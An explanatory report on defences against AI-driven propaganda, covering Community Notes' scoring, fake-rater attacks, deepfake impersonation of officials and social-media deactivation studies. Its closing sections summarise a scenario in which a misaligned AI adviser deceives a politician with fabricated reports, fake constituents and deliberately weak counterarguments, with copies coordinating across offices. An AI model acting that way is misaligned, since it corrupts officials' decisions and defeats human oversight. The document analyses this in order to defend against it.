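Personhood credentials are at an earlier stage. World ID, then the largest scheme, had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, less than 0.1% of the world's population. British Columbia was already issuing a similar credential. The EU's digital identity wallets could provide a basis for more, and Ireland expects to launch its wallet by the end of 2026, according to Biometric Update. Cryptographers are still working on the foundations. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining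 credentials that show a person is unique with evidence that they are reputable, which a credential alone does not provide.

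## Community Notes: corrections chosen by users who usually disagree

A verified account can still post a false claim, and X uses Community Notes to let its users decide whether and how to correct it. Volunteers propose short notes to add to misleading posts, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Posts spread much less once a note appears, but X displays only about one in ten proposed notes, usually after most of the audience has seen the post. AI now writes about half of the displayed notes, but people still rate them, so anyone who wants to control the notes has to recruit or fake raters.

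### From a proposed note to a displayed one

X launched the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Contributors must have been active on X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). A contributor who finds a post misleading writes a note explaining why in a sentence or two, usually with links to sources. Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

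About once an hour, software recalculates the scores and marks each note as helpful, unhelpful or needing more ratings. X displays only the helpful notes, which everyone sees directly below the post. When a note first qualifies as helpful, X waits briefly for further ratings before showing it. The status can change until the note is two weeks old, when X locks it.

X uses a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement between people with different views, because a simple majority vote would let the larger or better organised political camp attach notes to its opponents' posts. X publishes the code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so outsiders can check the results, though attackers can study the same data.

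### What the score measures

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the core of the algorithm. It counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts how user u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the average rating across all users and notes.
- i_u is the user's generosity, or how far this user tends to rate above or below the average.
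- i_n is the note's helpfulness score.
- f_u is the user's viewpoint, expressed as a position on a line.
- f_n is the note's slant on the same line.

The algorithm finds the values that best predict all the existing ratings, which places users who rate notes alike close together on the line. In practice, the line mostly corresponds to political orientation, although nobody labels users as left-wing or right-wing.

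The last term, f_u · f_n, is positive when the user and the note lean the same way. It accounts for the approval that a shared viewpoint would explain, and i_n measures the approval left over. Under the current rules, as described in *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the core model approves a note only if its i_n is at least 0.40 and its f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5. Since November 2025, X has also used a second model that can approve notes with fewer ratings.

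Suppose two notes each get 20 ratings, 16 of them "helpful". Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 and right-leaning ones +0.5. Every rater is equally generous, with μ + i_u = 0.3.

| | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | Overall approval | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | 0.20 | −1.0 |
| Note B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0 |

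With the users' values fixed, scoring a note means fitting a straight line to its ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis. The line's slope is f_n, and its height at viewpoint zero, minus the 0.3, is i_n. Note A's line falls from 1 on the left to 0 on the right and passes through 0.5 at viewpoint zero, so its i_n is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.20. Note B's line is flat at 0.8, so its i_n is 0.50. Only Note B passes the threshold of 0.40.

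The limit on f_n excludes some notes that would pass on i_n alone. Suppose equal numbers from each camp rate a note, and everyone on the left but only half of the right approves. Its i_n is 0.45, the same as if three-quarters of each camp had approved, but its f_n is −0.5, which disqualifies it.

Note B would still have to wait, because the algorithm pulls scores based on few ratings towards zero. Laprevotte calculates that the effect is the same as giving every note about nine extra ratings that show no helpfulness:

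i_n = average unexplained approval × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings. With 20 ratings, Note B scores 0.50 × 20 / 28.97, or about 0.35. It would need 36 equally favourable ratings to reach 0.40.

### The effect of a displayed note

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by X's own team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), summarises the best evidence on how notes affect sharing. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared posts that received a note with a "synthetic control", an estimate of how each post would have spread without one. Reposts fell by 46% after the note appeared. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found that spread fell by 62% on average, and that the odds of the author deleting the post were 103% higher. If 10% of authors would have deleted their posts anyway, that would raise the share to about 18%.

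Neither team could assign notes at random, so other differences between the posts may explain part of the effect. But the effect is large in both studies, and an estimate of roughly half is credible for the period after a note appears.

But that period begins late. Notes on X took an average of 26 hours to appear between 2021 and early 2025 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*). Research cited by Laprevotte found that roughly 80% of a post's engagement had already happened by the time its note became visible. A 46% cut in the remaining 20% would reduce total engagement by only about 9%.

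According to a study that Truong and colleagues cite, X displayed no note on 74% of the misleading posts for which somebody had written an accurate one. If notes cut total reposts by 9% on the other 26%, the reduction across all these posts would be about 2%. This estimate is rough because it treats every post as equally popular, but it is consistent with a finding cited by Laprevotte that introducing Community Notes reduced overall engagement with misinformation only slightly.

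Accuracy seems to be less of a problem. Medical professionals who examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines judged 97% to be entirely accurate. Vaccines are well documented, however, and notes on breaking news may be less reliable. People also trust notes more than generic warnings that a post is misleading, largely because a note explains what is wrong.

### Why most notes never appear

Contributors wrote 857,256 notes between November 2025 and August 2026, and X displayed 91,670 of them, or 10.7%. Many of the others had too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met all of the core model's conditions except the threshold for i_n. About a third had ratings favourable enough to pass eventually if more of the same kind came in. But 69% of the older notes in that group received no further ratings from eligible raters after the third day.

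Laprevotte proposes that X also display a note when its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes it has displayed before. In a replay of past data, this would have added 35,945 notes. Raters X had picked at random found these helpful about as often as the notes that only X's system had displayed (85.8% against 86.5%). But the rule would also help attackers promote notes. Five established accounts could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted displayed, up from 4.0%, so some of the present delay helps protect X from manipulation.

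More ratings do not help when the two camps disagree about the facts. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, a false rumour spread on X that a late update of 24,000 votes had included none for Spencer Pratt. Contributors wrote about fifty notes to correct the rumour, but X displayed none of them because raters could not agree (DiResta, 2026, *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*). This is a serious weakness against propaganda because many operators choose to spread divisive rumours about elections.

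Long waits also discourage contributors. Those whose notes never appear are less likely to keep writing them, and the share of contributors still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024.

### Meta ends fact-checking in the United States

Meta adopted X's open-source algorithm in 2025 for notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. YouTube has tested a similar feature. TikTok uses its version, Footnotes, alongside its fact-checkers, according to ISD, an organisation that studies extremism and disinformation.

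Meta's *Community Notes* describes two features that partly make up for the delay before notes appear. Meta notifies some people who reposted or commented on a post before it received a note, and it can attach the same note to nearly identical posts if contributors agree. However, a note does not limit who can see a post or how widely people can share it, and advertisements cannot receive notes.

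By September 2026 Meta had more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is only 0.036 notes per contributor. Meta also reported that over 200 million Americans had seen a note in July, but that figure does not show whether they saw it in time or believed it. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, reports that notes covered just 3% of the Instagram posts debunked by one fact-checking website. One website is a narrow benchmark, but outsiders cannot easily find a better one because Meta, unlike X, does not publish its ratings.

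Replacing fact-checkers with notes may also make the notes worse. Miller and colleagues cite research finding that community notes tend to build on professional fact-checks when they address common false claims. If the loss of Meta's money leads fact-checkers to publish less, contributors will have fewer sources to cite.

Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026, and is keeping its fact-checkers there until it considers the system ready. Its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its content policies, had warned in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that notes could contribute to harm in repressive states, some elections, and crises or conflicts. Agreement between users who usually disagree is weaker evidence that a note is accurate where people are afraid to rate notes on a government's claims honestly.

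### AI note writers

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Anyone can build one, but it must pass automated quality checks on 50 trial notes before its notes reach raters. X sends AI writers posts on which users have requested a note or asked whether a claim is true. A writer whose notes often succeed may submit more, up to 500 a day. X labels the notes as AI-generated for raters and scores them by the same rules as human ones.

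By June 2026 X's own Community Writer dominated the programme. It uses versions of Grok, the company's language model, to search the web and draft notes, and further models to reject weak drafts. Once at least three ratings have arrived, another model can delete a note that looks likely to fail, so that raters don't waste time on it. Miller and colleagues report the results for 2 to 29 June:

| Measure | Community Writer's share |
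|---|---|
| Proposed notes | 41% |
| Displayed notes | 52% |
| Views of displayed notes | 55% |
| Ratings used | 22% |

When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. The number of notes that X displays each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. Most of this increase seems to be additional coverage, since 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no human proposal. People are still necessary, because another 30% had no AI proposal.

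Earlier evaluations disagree about whether raters accept AI notes more readily than human notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) covers 31,464 AI notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of them, more than double the rate for human notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones.

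Timing explains much of the difference. Li and Bakker's AI writer had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51 for human notes). Across 108,169 individual ratings, the AI notes were rated more highly than human notes. Their advantage was about 10 percentage points among politically neutral users and similar among left-leaning users, but only about 1 point among right-leaning users. The AI notes also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, the area most relevant to defence against AI propaganda.

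These evaluations measure raters' approval, which is only indirect evidence of accuracy. X trained one of the Community Writer's models on what raters had found helpful, which could teach it to avoid true statements that one camp dislikes. An independent accuracy check of a random sample of AI notes would be more informative than another comparison of acceptance rates.

DiResta reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system, and that X's owner frequently amplifies election conspiracy theories. X has published the Community Writer's code, and users can still reject its notes. But users can only choose from the proposed notes, so a company that writes most of them has considerable influence over which posts get corrected.

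### Faking agreement between camps

An attacker can't push a note past the threshold by adding a thousand similar accounts, because the viewpoint term f_u · f_n would account for most of their approval. The accounts have to look as if they disagree. Selvam and colleagues, who include X staff, simulated such an attack. Each fake account first rates existing notes as a left-wing, moderate or right-wing user would, which gives the accounts a range of apparent viewpoints. They then all rate the same target note as helpful, and the algorithm treats this as agreement across camps.

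AI makes the first stage easier. The researchers trained a small model to predict a note's score and slant from its text, so they could choose suitable ratings for the accounts before the real scores were public. Preparing the text of every note for this model cost at most $20. In the simulation, 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes spread across most of the normal range of viewpoints.

The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings would lift recent notes' scores above 0.40. Fewer than ten were enough for 7.0% of notes scoring below the median if the attacker used the range of viewpoints achieved in the simulation, and for 10.7% if it could reach the most extreme viewpoints. No note scoring below −0.05 could be promoted with so few ratings. The researchers estimated that an attack needing ten ratings would cost $30.50, almost all of it for phone plans, because contributors need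 a number from a trusted carrier.

They also found that an unhelpful rating can sometimes raise a note's score. Suppose everyone who has rated a note has a viewpoint of about −0.5 and approves of it. If someone at −1 then disapproves, the line through the ratings tilts upwards to the right, which raises its height at zero and therefore the note's score. This is hard to defend on principle, even if it is rare.

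These figures describe the core formula without X's other safeguards. X looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and displays a note only if it has at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint line. An attacker with varied accounts could easily supply those ratings, but would have more trouble hiding the repeated use of the same accounts.

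After this research, X added a stronger safeguard. It asks randomly chosen contributors to rate notes, calculates a separate score from their answers, and does not display a note if the two scores differ too much. If X sampled 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to have the same number in the sample, raising the cost per note from about $30 to $3,000. A government could still afford that for an important note, but it would have to run about 1,000 convincing accounts.

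Blocking accurate notes is easier than promoting bad ones, because it takes little to keep most notes below the threshold for display. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could block 24.4% of the notes it targeted under the existing rules. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 users. When about 12% of them consistently marked down helpful notes, the algorithm displayed only unhelpful notes. The attackers didn't have to coordinate, because there were enough of them to shift the consensus that the algorithm uses to identify unreliable raters.

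That breakdown is less likely on X than in the simulation. X has about 1.5 million raters, so 12% would be 180,000 accounts. The simulated ratings also depend on assumptions about how people behave. An attack on selected notes is a more realistic danger, and Truong and colleagues estimate that 5% to 20% of raters could be enough to carry it out.

Real people have already organised to vote down notes. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a conspiracy channel on Telegram, Shadow of Ezra, that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on one of its claims. The note had reached helpful status after about three hours and lost it roughly a day later. The appeal may have contributed to this change, though other users could also have caused it. Journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. Personhood credentials would make fake raters more expensive,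 but they would not stop a campaign by genuine subscribers.

### Claims that a note cannot correct

A note works best against a claim that readers can check, such as an invented vote count or an old photograph presented as new. A one-sided selection of true facts can get past both Community Notes and an AI assistant that checks facts. Contributors may add the missing context, but both camps have to agree that the omission is misleading, and the post's supporters can reasonably answer that every political post leaves something out. X's quality checks for AI writers also penalise notes that express an opinion. This helps to keep the notes neutral but discourages the AI writers from judging whether an argument is balanced.

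AI swarms can also reword the same false claim many times. Meta extends a note only to identical or nearly identical posts, so each version with new wording and images might need its own note and its own raters. AI writers could draft those notes quickly, but the number of human ratings would not grow as fast.

And notes cover only public posts. Contributors cannot attach one to a private message or to a conversation with a chatbot.

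## Shielding decision makers and cutting people off from networks

Some defences focus on people who hold power, such as politicians, civil servants and executives, and their staff, because Community Notes cannot protect a minister who gets a private message from someone posing as a colleague. Impostors with AI-generated voices have been contacting such people since at least 2023, and calling the person they claim to be on a known number can expose many of them. Cutting people off from social media is more drastic, and the evidence for it is weaker. In the largest experiment, Americans who left Facebook or Instagram for the last weeks of the 2020 election campaign took less part in politics, but their opinions hardly changed.

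### Why protect a few people first

An attacker can influence legislation without changing public opinion. If a legislature of 100 members is about to pass a bill by 51 votes to 49, two changed votes will defeat it. Protecting legislators and their staff is also much cheaper than protecting the public. If each member has 20 staff, spending $5,000 a year on each of the 2,100 people would cost $10.5 million a year. The same spending per person on 10 million adults would cost $50 billion.

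Buterin suggests equipping decision makers first, for a similar reason. In the *AI 2027* scenario, everything important happens within one election cycle, so the tools only have to reach the people making decisions in that period. He counts programmers and other staff at some companies among them, and says from experience that many decision makers are already comfortable consulting several AIs.

It is harder to say where the list of people to shield should end. In *Information warfare historically revolved around human conduits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, trevor (2023) argues that large-scale propaganda works mainly by creating "human conduits", people who accept a message and pass it on to their friends. People trust friends more than posters or broadcasts, and clever conduits improve the message as they spread it. On this view, a well-connected journalist or retired diplomat may be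 as valuable a target as a serving official.

In March 2026, an AI-generated video of Iranian missiles devastating Tel Aviv got millions of views on social media. *‘Tel Aviv Destroyed’* (Lax, 2026), an opinion piece by a contributor to a media watchdog, reports that the video fooled an unnamed former French ambassador to Israel. Nothing suggests that this affected any government's decisions. But a false video becomes more believable when someone with relevant experience accepts it, and a programme to protect decision makers would not have covered the ambassador if it were limited to serving officials.

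### Impostors with familiar voices

Most documented attempts to manipulate officials rely on impersonation and require little skill in argument. According to the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), the impostor usually sends a text or an AI-generated voice message in a senior official's name, raises a subject the target knows well, and almost immediately asks to move to an encrypted app such as Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp.

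The conversation there may turn to trade or security negotiations, a possible meeting with the president or a seat on a company's board. The impostor may then ask for money, a copy of a passport or an introduction to somebody else. Impostors also commonly ask for an authentication code, which lets them copy the target's contact list and find new targets and the names of people those targets trust. In its first alert about the campaign, in May 2025, the FBI warned that access to one official's account could help an attacker reach other officials in this way.

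In the summer of 2025, someone posing as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, tried to reach at least three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor by text, Signal and voicemail, according to a State Department cable described in Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* (2025). An American official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". A few months earlier, someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had messaged and called politicians and business executives. The caller seemed to have obtained the contacts from Wiles's personal phone, and some people heard a voice like hers.

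A live video call can be more convincing. In September 2024 the office of Ben Cardin, an American senator, received an email that appeared to come from Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin had met Kuleba before, and the impostor looked and sounded the same on the video call that followed, according to a Senate security notice reported by SecurityWeek. Cardin and his staff became suspicious only when the caller asked politically charged questions about the coming American election and demanded to know whether Cardin supported long-range missile strikes on Russian territory. The caller was probably trying to get a damaging quotation.

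Criminals have gained far more from the same method than anyone is known to have gained politically. *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister's Secretary using deepfake technology* (Shin Min Daily News, 2026) describes a fraud in Singapore that cost a businessman more than S$4.9 million. The fraudsters invited him to a supposed government meeting about the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz and had him sign a confidentiality agreement. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) reports that, in what appears to be the same case, a fake version of Singapore's prime minister joined a Zoom call and thanked the victim for his time.

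The known cases probably give a distorted picture of how well impersonation works. A company notices when its money disappears, but a foreign minister who tells someone impersonating Marco Rubio something useful about a negotiation may never find out, and a government that does find out has reasons to keep quiet. The public record therefore contains many thefts and failed approaches to officials, but little information about successful political deception.

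Shielding officials also does not protect people who trust an official's voice. In October 2026 the FBI warned that scammers were cloning the voices of candidates in the American midterm elections to steal money and voters' data (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*).

### Calling back on a known number

The simplest defence is a call-back check. The recipient of a request ends the conversation, finds the supposed sender's number in an independent source, such as an official directory, and calls it. Even an attacker who can perfectly imitate a face, a voice and a writing style would have to control the genuine number to pass this check.

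Looking for flaws in the fake is much less reliable. The FBI recommends checking for distorted hands, inaccurate shadows and delays in the voice, but admits that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, told reporters after the Rubio case that deepfake makers were gaining the advantage over detection. In Cardin's case, the caller's questions exposed the deception, but a more patient impostor would have asked less suspicious ones.

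A call-back check fails if the attacker has taken over the real account. In June 2026 the FBI warned that Russian intelligence officers were trying to steal the backup recovery keys of high-risk Signal users (Muncaster, 2026, *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing*). With a stolen key, an impostor could read old messages and learn what two people normally discuss and how they address each other. The safest check therefore uses a different channel from the one that carried the request. The FBI also recommends that families agree on a secret word. Colleagues could do the same if they choose the word in person and never type it into a chat.

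Getting people to make the call is harder. A junior employee may not dare question an urgent order from the chief executive, and an agreement like the one in Singapore can make a victim afraid to ask anyone for advice. Organisations can remove some of this pressure by making the check compulsory for certain requests, so nobody has to accuse a superior of being fake. They can also require a second person to approve large payments.

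These rules have to cover staff as well as leaders. In November 2026 American authorities accused three men of using deepfakes to defraud businesses of $129 million (Kapko, 2026, *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*). The men allegedly impersonated chief executives and lawyers but contacted accounting staff, who could send the money, so even perfect protection for the chief executives would not have helped.

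### Device-free rooms, staff screening and isolated juries

Governments already shield some decisions from outside influence, though mostly to keep secrets. Officials who discuss highly classified information often have to leave their phones outside the room. This stops a compromised phone from recording the conversation and prevents anyone from sending the participants a misleading message during the meeting. It does not protect them from misleading material they read beforehand, and without their phones they cannot quickly check a doubtful claim.

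Before staff get access to secrets, investigators typically look at their identity, finances, criminal record and foreign contacts. This screening can catch someone who is working for another government or is vulnerable to blackmail, but it will not catch a loyal aide who has come to believe something false or who pastes an AI system's summary into a briefing without checking it. As AI-written material spreads, such honest mistakes may become a more common route for influence than deliberate betrayal.

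Jury sequestration is the closest existing example of isolating decision makers from persuasion. A judge orders the jurors to stay together, usually in a hotel, and court officers restrict their access to news and other people until the trial ends. Courts do this rarely because it is expensive and hard on the jurors. The jury in O.J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial lived this way for more than eight months.

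Sequestration is tolerable for jurors because they decide a limited set of questions, hear both sides present evidence under rules that a judge enforces, and then go home. A finance minister decides hundreds of questions, many of which depend on outside events, and has no neutral judge to choose what evidence to admit. A government could still borrow parts of the procedure for a single important decision. For example, before a vote on going to war, a cabinet could spend a day without devices, hear assigned advocates for and against, and have staff outside the room verify disputed facts.

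### Less exposure to social media and data collection

In a reply to a comment on the LessWrong post, trevor wrote that getting people off social media would be "a big win". The post mainly warns that AI-run accounts could search a social network for the people best able to spread a message and focus on them. People who share this concern also recommend covering webcams and keeping smartphones out of bedrooms and rooms used for sensitive conversations, so that fewer sensors record people's reactions.

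This advice reflects a fear that a company or intelligence agency could use such records to find the one message that works on a particular person. There is little public evidence that anyone can do this well. In the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, tailoring replies to a person's posting history barely made them more persuasive. Large technology companies have not obviously succeeded in steering elections or public opinion in their own interest either, though a subtle enough campaign would be hard to detect from outside.

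Data collection is a more immediate danger because it helps impostors. The person who posed as Wiles apparently needed her contacts more than psychological profiles of those contacts. Keeping private numbers, travel plans and recordings off the internet makes impersonation harder. Public figures can do little to keep their voices private, since anyone can find hours of their recorded speeches.

### Paying people to leave Facebook in 2018

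There is no known trial of cutting officials off from social media. The nearest evidence comes from two experiments in which researchers paid ordinary Americans to deactivate their accounts before an election. Deactivation removed everything on the platform, including friends' posts, accurate news, advertisements and any propaganda, so the experiments cannot isolate the effect of propaganda. They do give some idea of what a person gains and loses by leaving.

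Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, studied the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They asked Facebook users (2,844 people, according to an earlier version of the paper) how much they would need to be paid to leave Facebook for four weeks. They then randomly assigned some of these users to deactivate their accounts and verified that they had done so.

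People who left knew less about the news and became less politically polarised. They also reported greater well-being. They did not simply move to other websites, since their total time online fell, and they spent more time socialising with family and friends and watching television alone. Many continued to use Facebook less after the experiment. The payment people wanted for staying away fell by 14% after the four weeks, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*

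Lower polarisation might make people less receptive to divisive propaganda, but knowing less about current events may make it harder for them to spot false claims about those events.

### Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, ran a much larger experiment with researchers from Meta, which owns both platforms. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. The main samples were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had been spending more than 15 minutes a day on the platform.

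The researchers randomly assigned 27% of each sample, about 5,400 people on Facebook and 4,200 on Instagram, to stay off the platform for the six weeks before election day in return for $150. Everyone else, the control group, received $25 for staying off it for the first week. This short break made the two groups' experiences more alike, so people would be less likely to guess what the researchers expected of them. It also meant the experiment measured the effect of roughly five additional weeks without the platform.

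Some people returned early and gave up the payment. The researchers therefore measured how fully each person had complied:

compliance = (control group's average use − this person's use) / control group's average use

Here "use" means the share of days on which someone viewed at least five pieces of content. If the control group used Facebook on 80% of days and one participant on 20%, that participant's compliance is (80 − 20) / 80 = 0.75. If the paid group had an average compliance of 0.75 and scored 0.6 points lower than the control group on some measure, the estimated effect of leaving completely would be a drop of about 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8 points. The full calculation also adjusts for people's earlier answers and characteristics.

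The table compares the main findings of the two experiments.

| Outcome | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News knowledge | Fell | Fell in secondary analyses; no significant change in overall political knowledge | Not among the headline findings |
| Polarisation | Fell | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Political participation | Not among the headline findings | Fell, mainly online | Fell, mainly online |
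| Turnout | Not among the headline findings | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Vote choice | Not among the headline findings | Possibly fewer net votes for Trump | Not among the headline findings |

It is uncertain whether leaving Facebook affected how people voted. People who left reported fewer votes for Donald Trump, net of votes for Joe Biden, but the difference was not statistically significant by the standard the researchers had set in advance, which they had adjusted because they were testing many outcomes. Testing 20 outcomes at the usual 5% level produces about one false positive on average, even if nothing has changed. The votes were also self-reported, whereas the researchers checked turnout against state records.

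Leaving Facebook may also have reduced belief in false stories circulating online. Matthew Gentzkow told PsyPost he was surprised that this effect was detectable, because most users see relatively little misinformation. That may also help to explain why political views changed so little, since people who left Facebook avoided a small amount of misinformation along with a large amount of ordinary content.

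The 2020 result on polarisation deserves more weight because the sample was much larger and the estimates were precise. The difference from 2018 could also be due to the election itself. Views in a presidential contest may be too firmly set for five weeks without one platform to change them, especially when people still hear about the campaign from television and friends.

### What the experiments leave open

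The participants were an unusual group. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, of whom 673,388 clicked on the invitation and 52,821, about 0.5% of those invited, agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate their accounts. People who would not give up Facebook for $150 may depend on it more, and leaving could affect them differently. Officials differ from both groups because they have staff to brief them and attackers may target them individually.

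The experiments also cut off individuals while everyone around them stayed connected. Participants could still hear about a viral rumour from a spouse or use WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. If a government or company suspended an entire network during an emergency, it would interrupt the chain of people passing the rumour on, which might work much better against memetic manipulation because it depends on such chains. But Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues point out that their experiment cannot show the wider effects of removing a platform for everyone.

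A shutdown would also do much more harm. It would block corrections, emergency information and legitimate campaigning along with the rumour. The loss of online political participation in the 2020 experiment is a mild version of this problem. A government that was losing an election could also use a foreign influence operation as an excuse for a shutdown. A voluntary break for a few officials is far easier to justify than an order that cuts off millions of people.

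Those officials would still probably benefit only modestly from leaving social media. It would save them time and remove one way for impostors and fake public anger to reach them, but they would depend more on whoever told them what was happening outside.

### A politician with one trusted AI adviser

That dependence is the subject of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 post about AI advisers in government. It assumes that AI systems outperform people at every task that can be done remotely, and that one such system is trying to make officials believe something false, perhaps because a foreign state tampered with its training or because it is seeking power for itself.

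In the post's main example, an AI tells a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. Over the following month, other evidence seems to confirm it. The chief of staff says the adviser has been absent a lot. A think tank publishes a report, fabricated by the AI, purporting to show that the adviser's foreign policy recommendations have consistently been wrong. Constituents, some of them fictitious, email to demand action on an issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for arguments against the accusation, the AI gives the weakest ones it can find.

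The politician also has a good reason to trust the AI. They once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and their state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Since then, the AI has been right about many surprising things, so the politician may never think to investigate the accusation, even though it is surprising too.

The example shows why it matters where evidence comes from. Suppose the politician begins by thinking there is a 2% chance that the adviser is disloyal, which is odds of 1 to 49. Suppose also that each piece of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the adviser is disloyal as if the adviser is loyal. Bayes' rule then gives:

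odds after the evidence = odds before × 3^k

Here k is the number of independent pieces. With six of them, the odds become 729 to 49, a probability of about 94%. If all six repeat one claim from the same AI, k is 1 and the probability is about 6%. The politician in the example sees six sources and concludes that the case is overwhelming.

The post argues that governments are adopting AI fast enough for this to happen. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network, and many legislative staff already use AI to summarise bills and prepare for debates. The post also argues that telling the politician the truth may not be enough, because the AI may decide which messages the politician sees and how to summarise them, and a correction that does get through is one voice against many.

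### Officials already deal with biased advisers

A commenter on the post was less worried. They argued that human technical advisers are often biased too, for example by exaggerating threats in their own field, and that politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little. This causes bad decisions but has not destroyed democracies. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause similar problems unless the world became too complicated for officials to understand their choices, even with help from opposing experts.

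The post's author replied that a human adviser rarely influences many decision makers at once, and that officials have so far mostly judged for themselves whether an adviser is right. An AI could serve a whole government, read and summarise nearly everything its officials receive, and gradually take over that judgement. The commenter agreed that officials would be strongly tempted to defer to such capable systems, but thought the danger would come from the AI's competence and the trust it had earned. Because this could happen even if the AI had no special talent for changing minds, the commenter found it misleading to call the problem persuasion.

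The commenter's distinction helps in choosing a defence. A warning about persuasive intent does little for people who rely on an AI because its answers are usually better than their own. Officials would instead need separate ways to check important claims, and enough staff who still have the expertise to use them.

For current systems, the comparison with human advisers is mostly reassuring, because a minister can still check advice by telephoning an economist or visiting a flooded town. It becomes less reassuring if the economist, the chief of staff and the regional office all prepare their answers with the same model. This could happen well before any AI is superhuman at every task.

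### Several advisers without a shared memory

The post suggests that governments use AIs with conflicting goals and give them a real opportunity to catch each other's lies, including access to the same documents and a way to report problems to people. It also suggests avoiding a large memory shared by all copies of one AI across the government. Without it, the copy that advises a politician would find it harder to arrange supporting evidence with copies in other offices.

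Suppose three AI advisers each have a 10% chance of giving a wrong answer, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two of them are wrong is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

A majority vote would therefore be wrong 2.8% of the time (assuming a yes-or-no question), compared with 10% for one adviser. If there is also a 5% chance that something the three advisers share, such as a false claim in their training data, misleads them all at once, the majority is wrong in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or about 7.7% of cases. Most of these errors come from the shared cause, and adding a fourth or fifth similar adviser would do little to reduce those errors.

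Independence therefore matters more than the number of advisers. Three products that all run on one company's model would give a false sense of security. Separate memories don't make copies of a model independent either, because copies with the same hidden aim might push in the same direction without communicating. They could also coordinate through ordinary shared documents, as *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* acknowledges. Removing the shared memory also has a drawback, since one department's AI could no longer draw on what another department had learned.

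Even honest disagreement between AIs may not help a busy official, who might start to distrust all of them, arbitrarily pick a favourite or dismiss the conflict as an ordinary error. According to the post, officials who distrust their AIs will probably work more slowly and lose out to those who don't. A government can reduce this pressure by reserving the slower procedure for a few kinds of decision, such as dismissing a senior adviser or using force. It can also require staff to trace each important claim to its original source, which would have exposed the six false confirmations.

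Other proposals in the post depend on people outside the government. Independent researchers could test whether models lie and publicise the results, and an AI company that learned of a particular lie could retrain its model to stop repeating it. According to the post, none of these measures is likely to solve the problem alone. They are also untested in government, and current models were poor at detecting subtle manipulation from text in the experiments on AI assistants for ordinary users.

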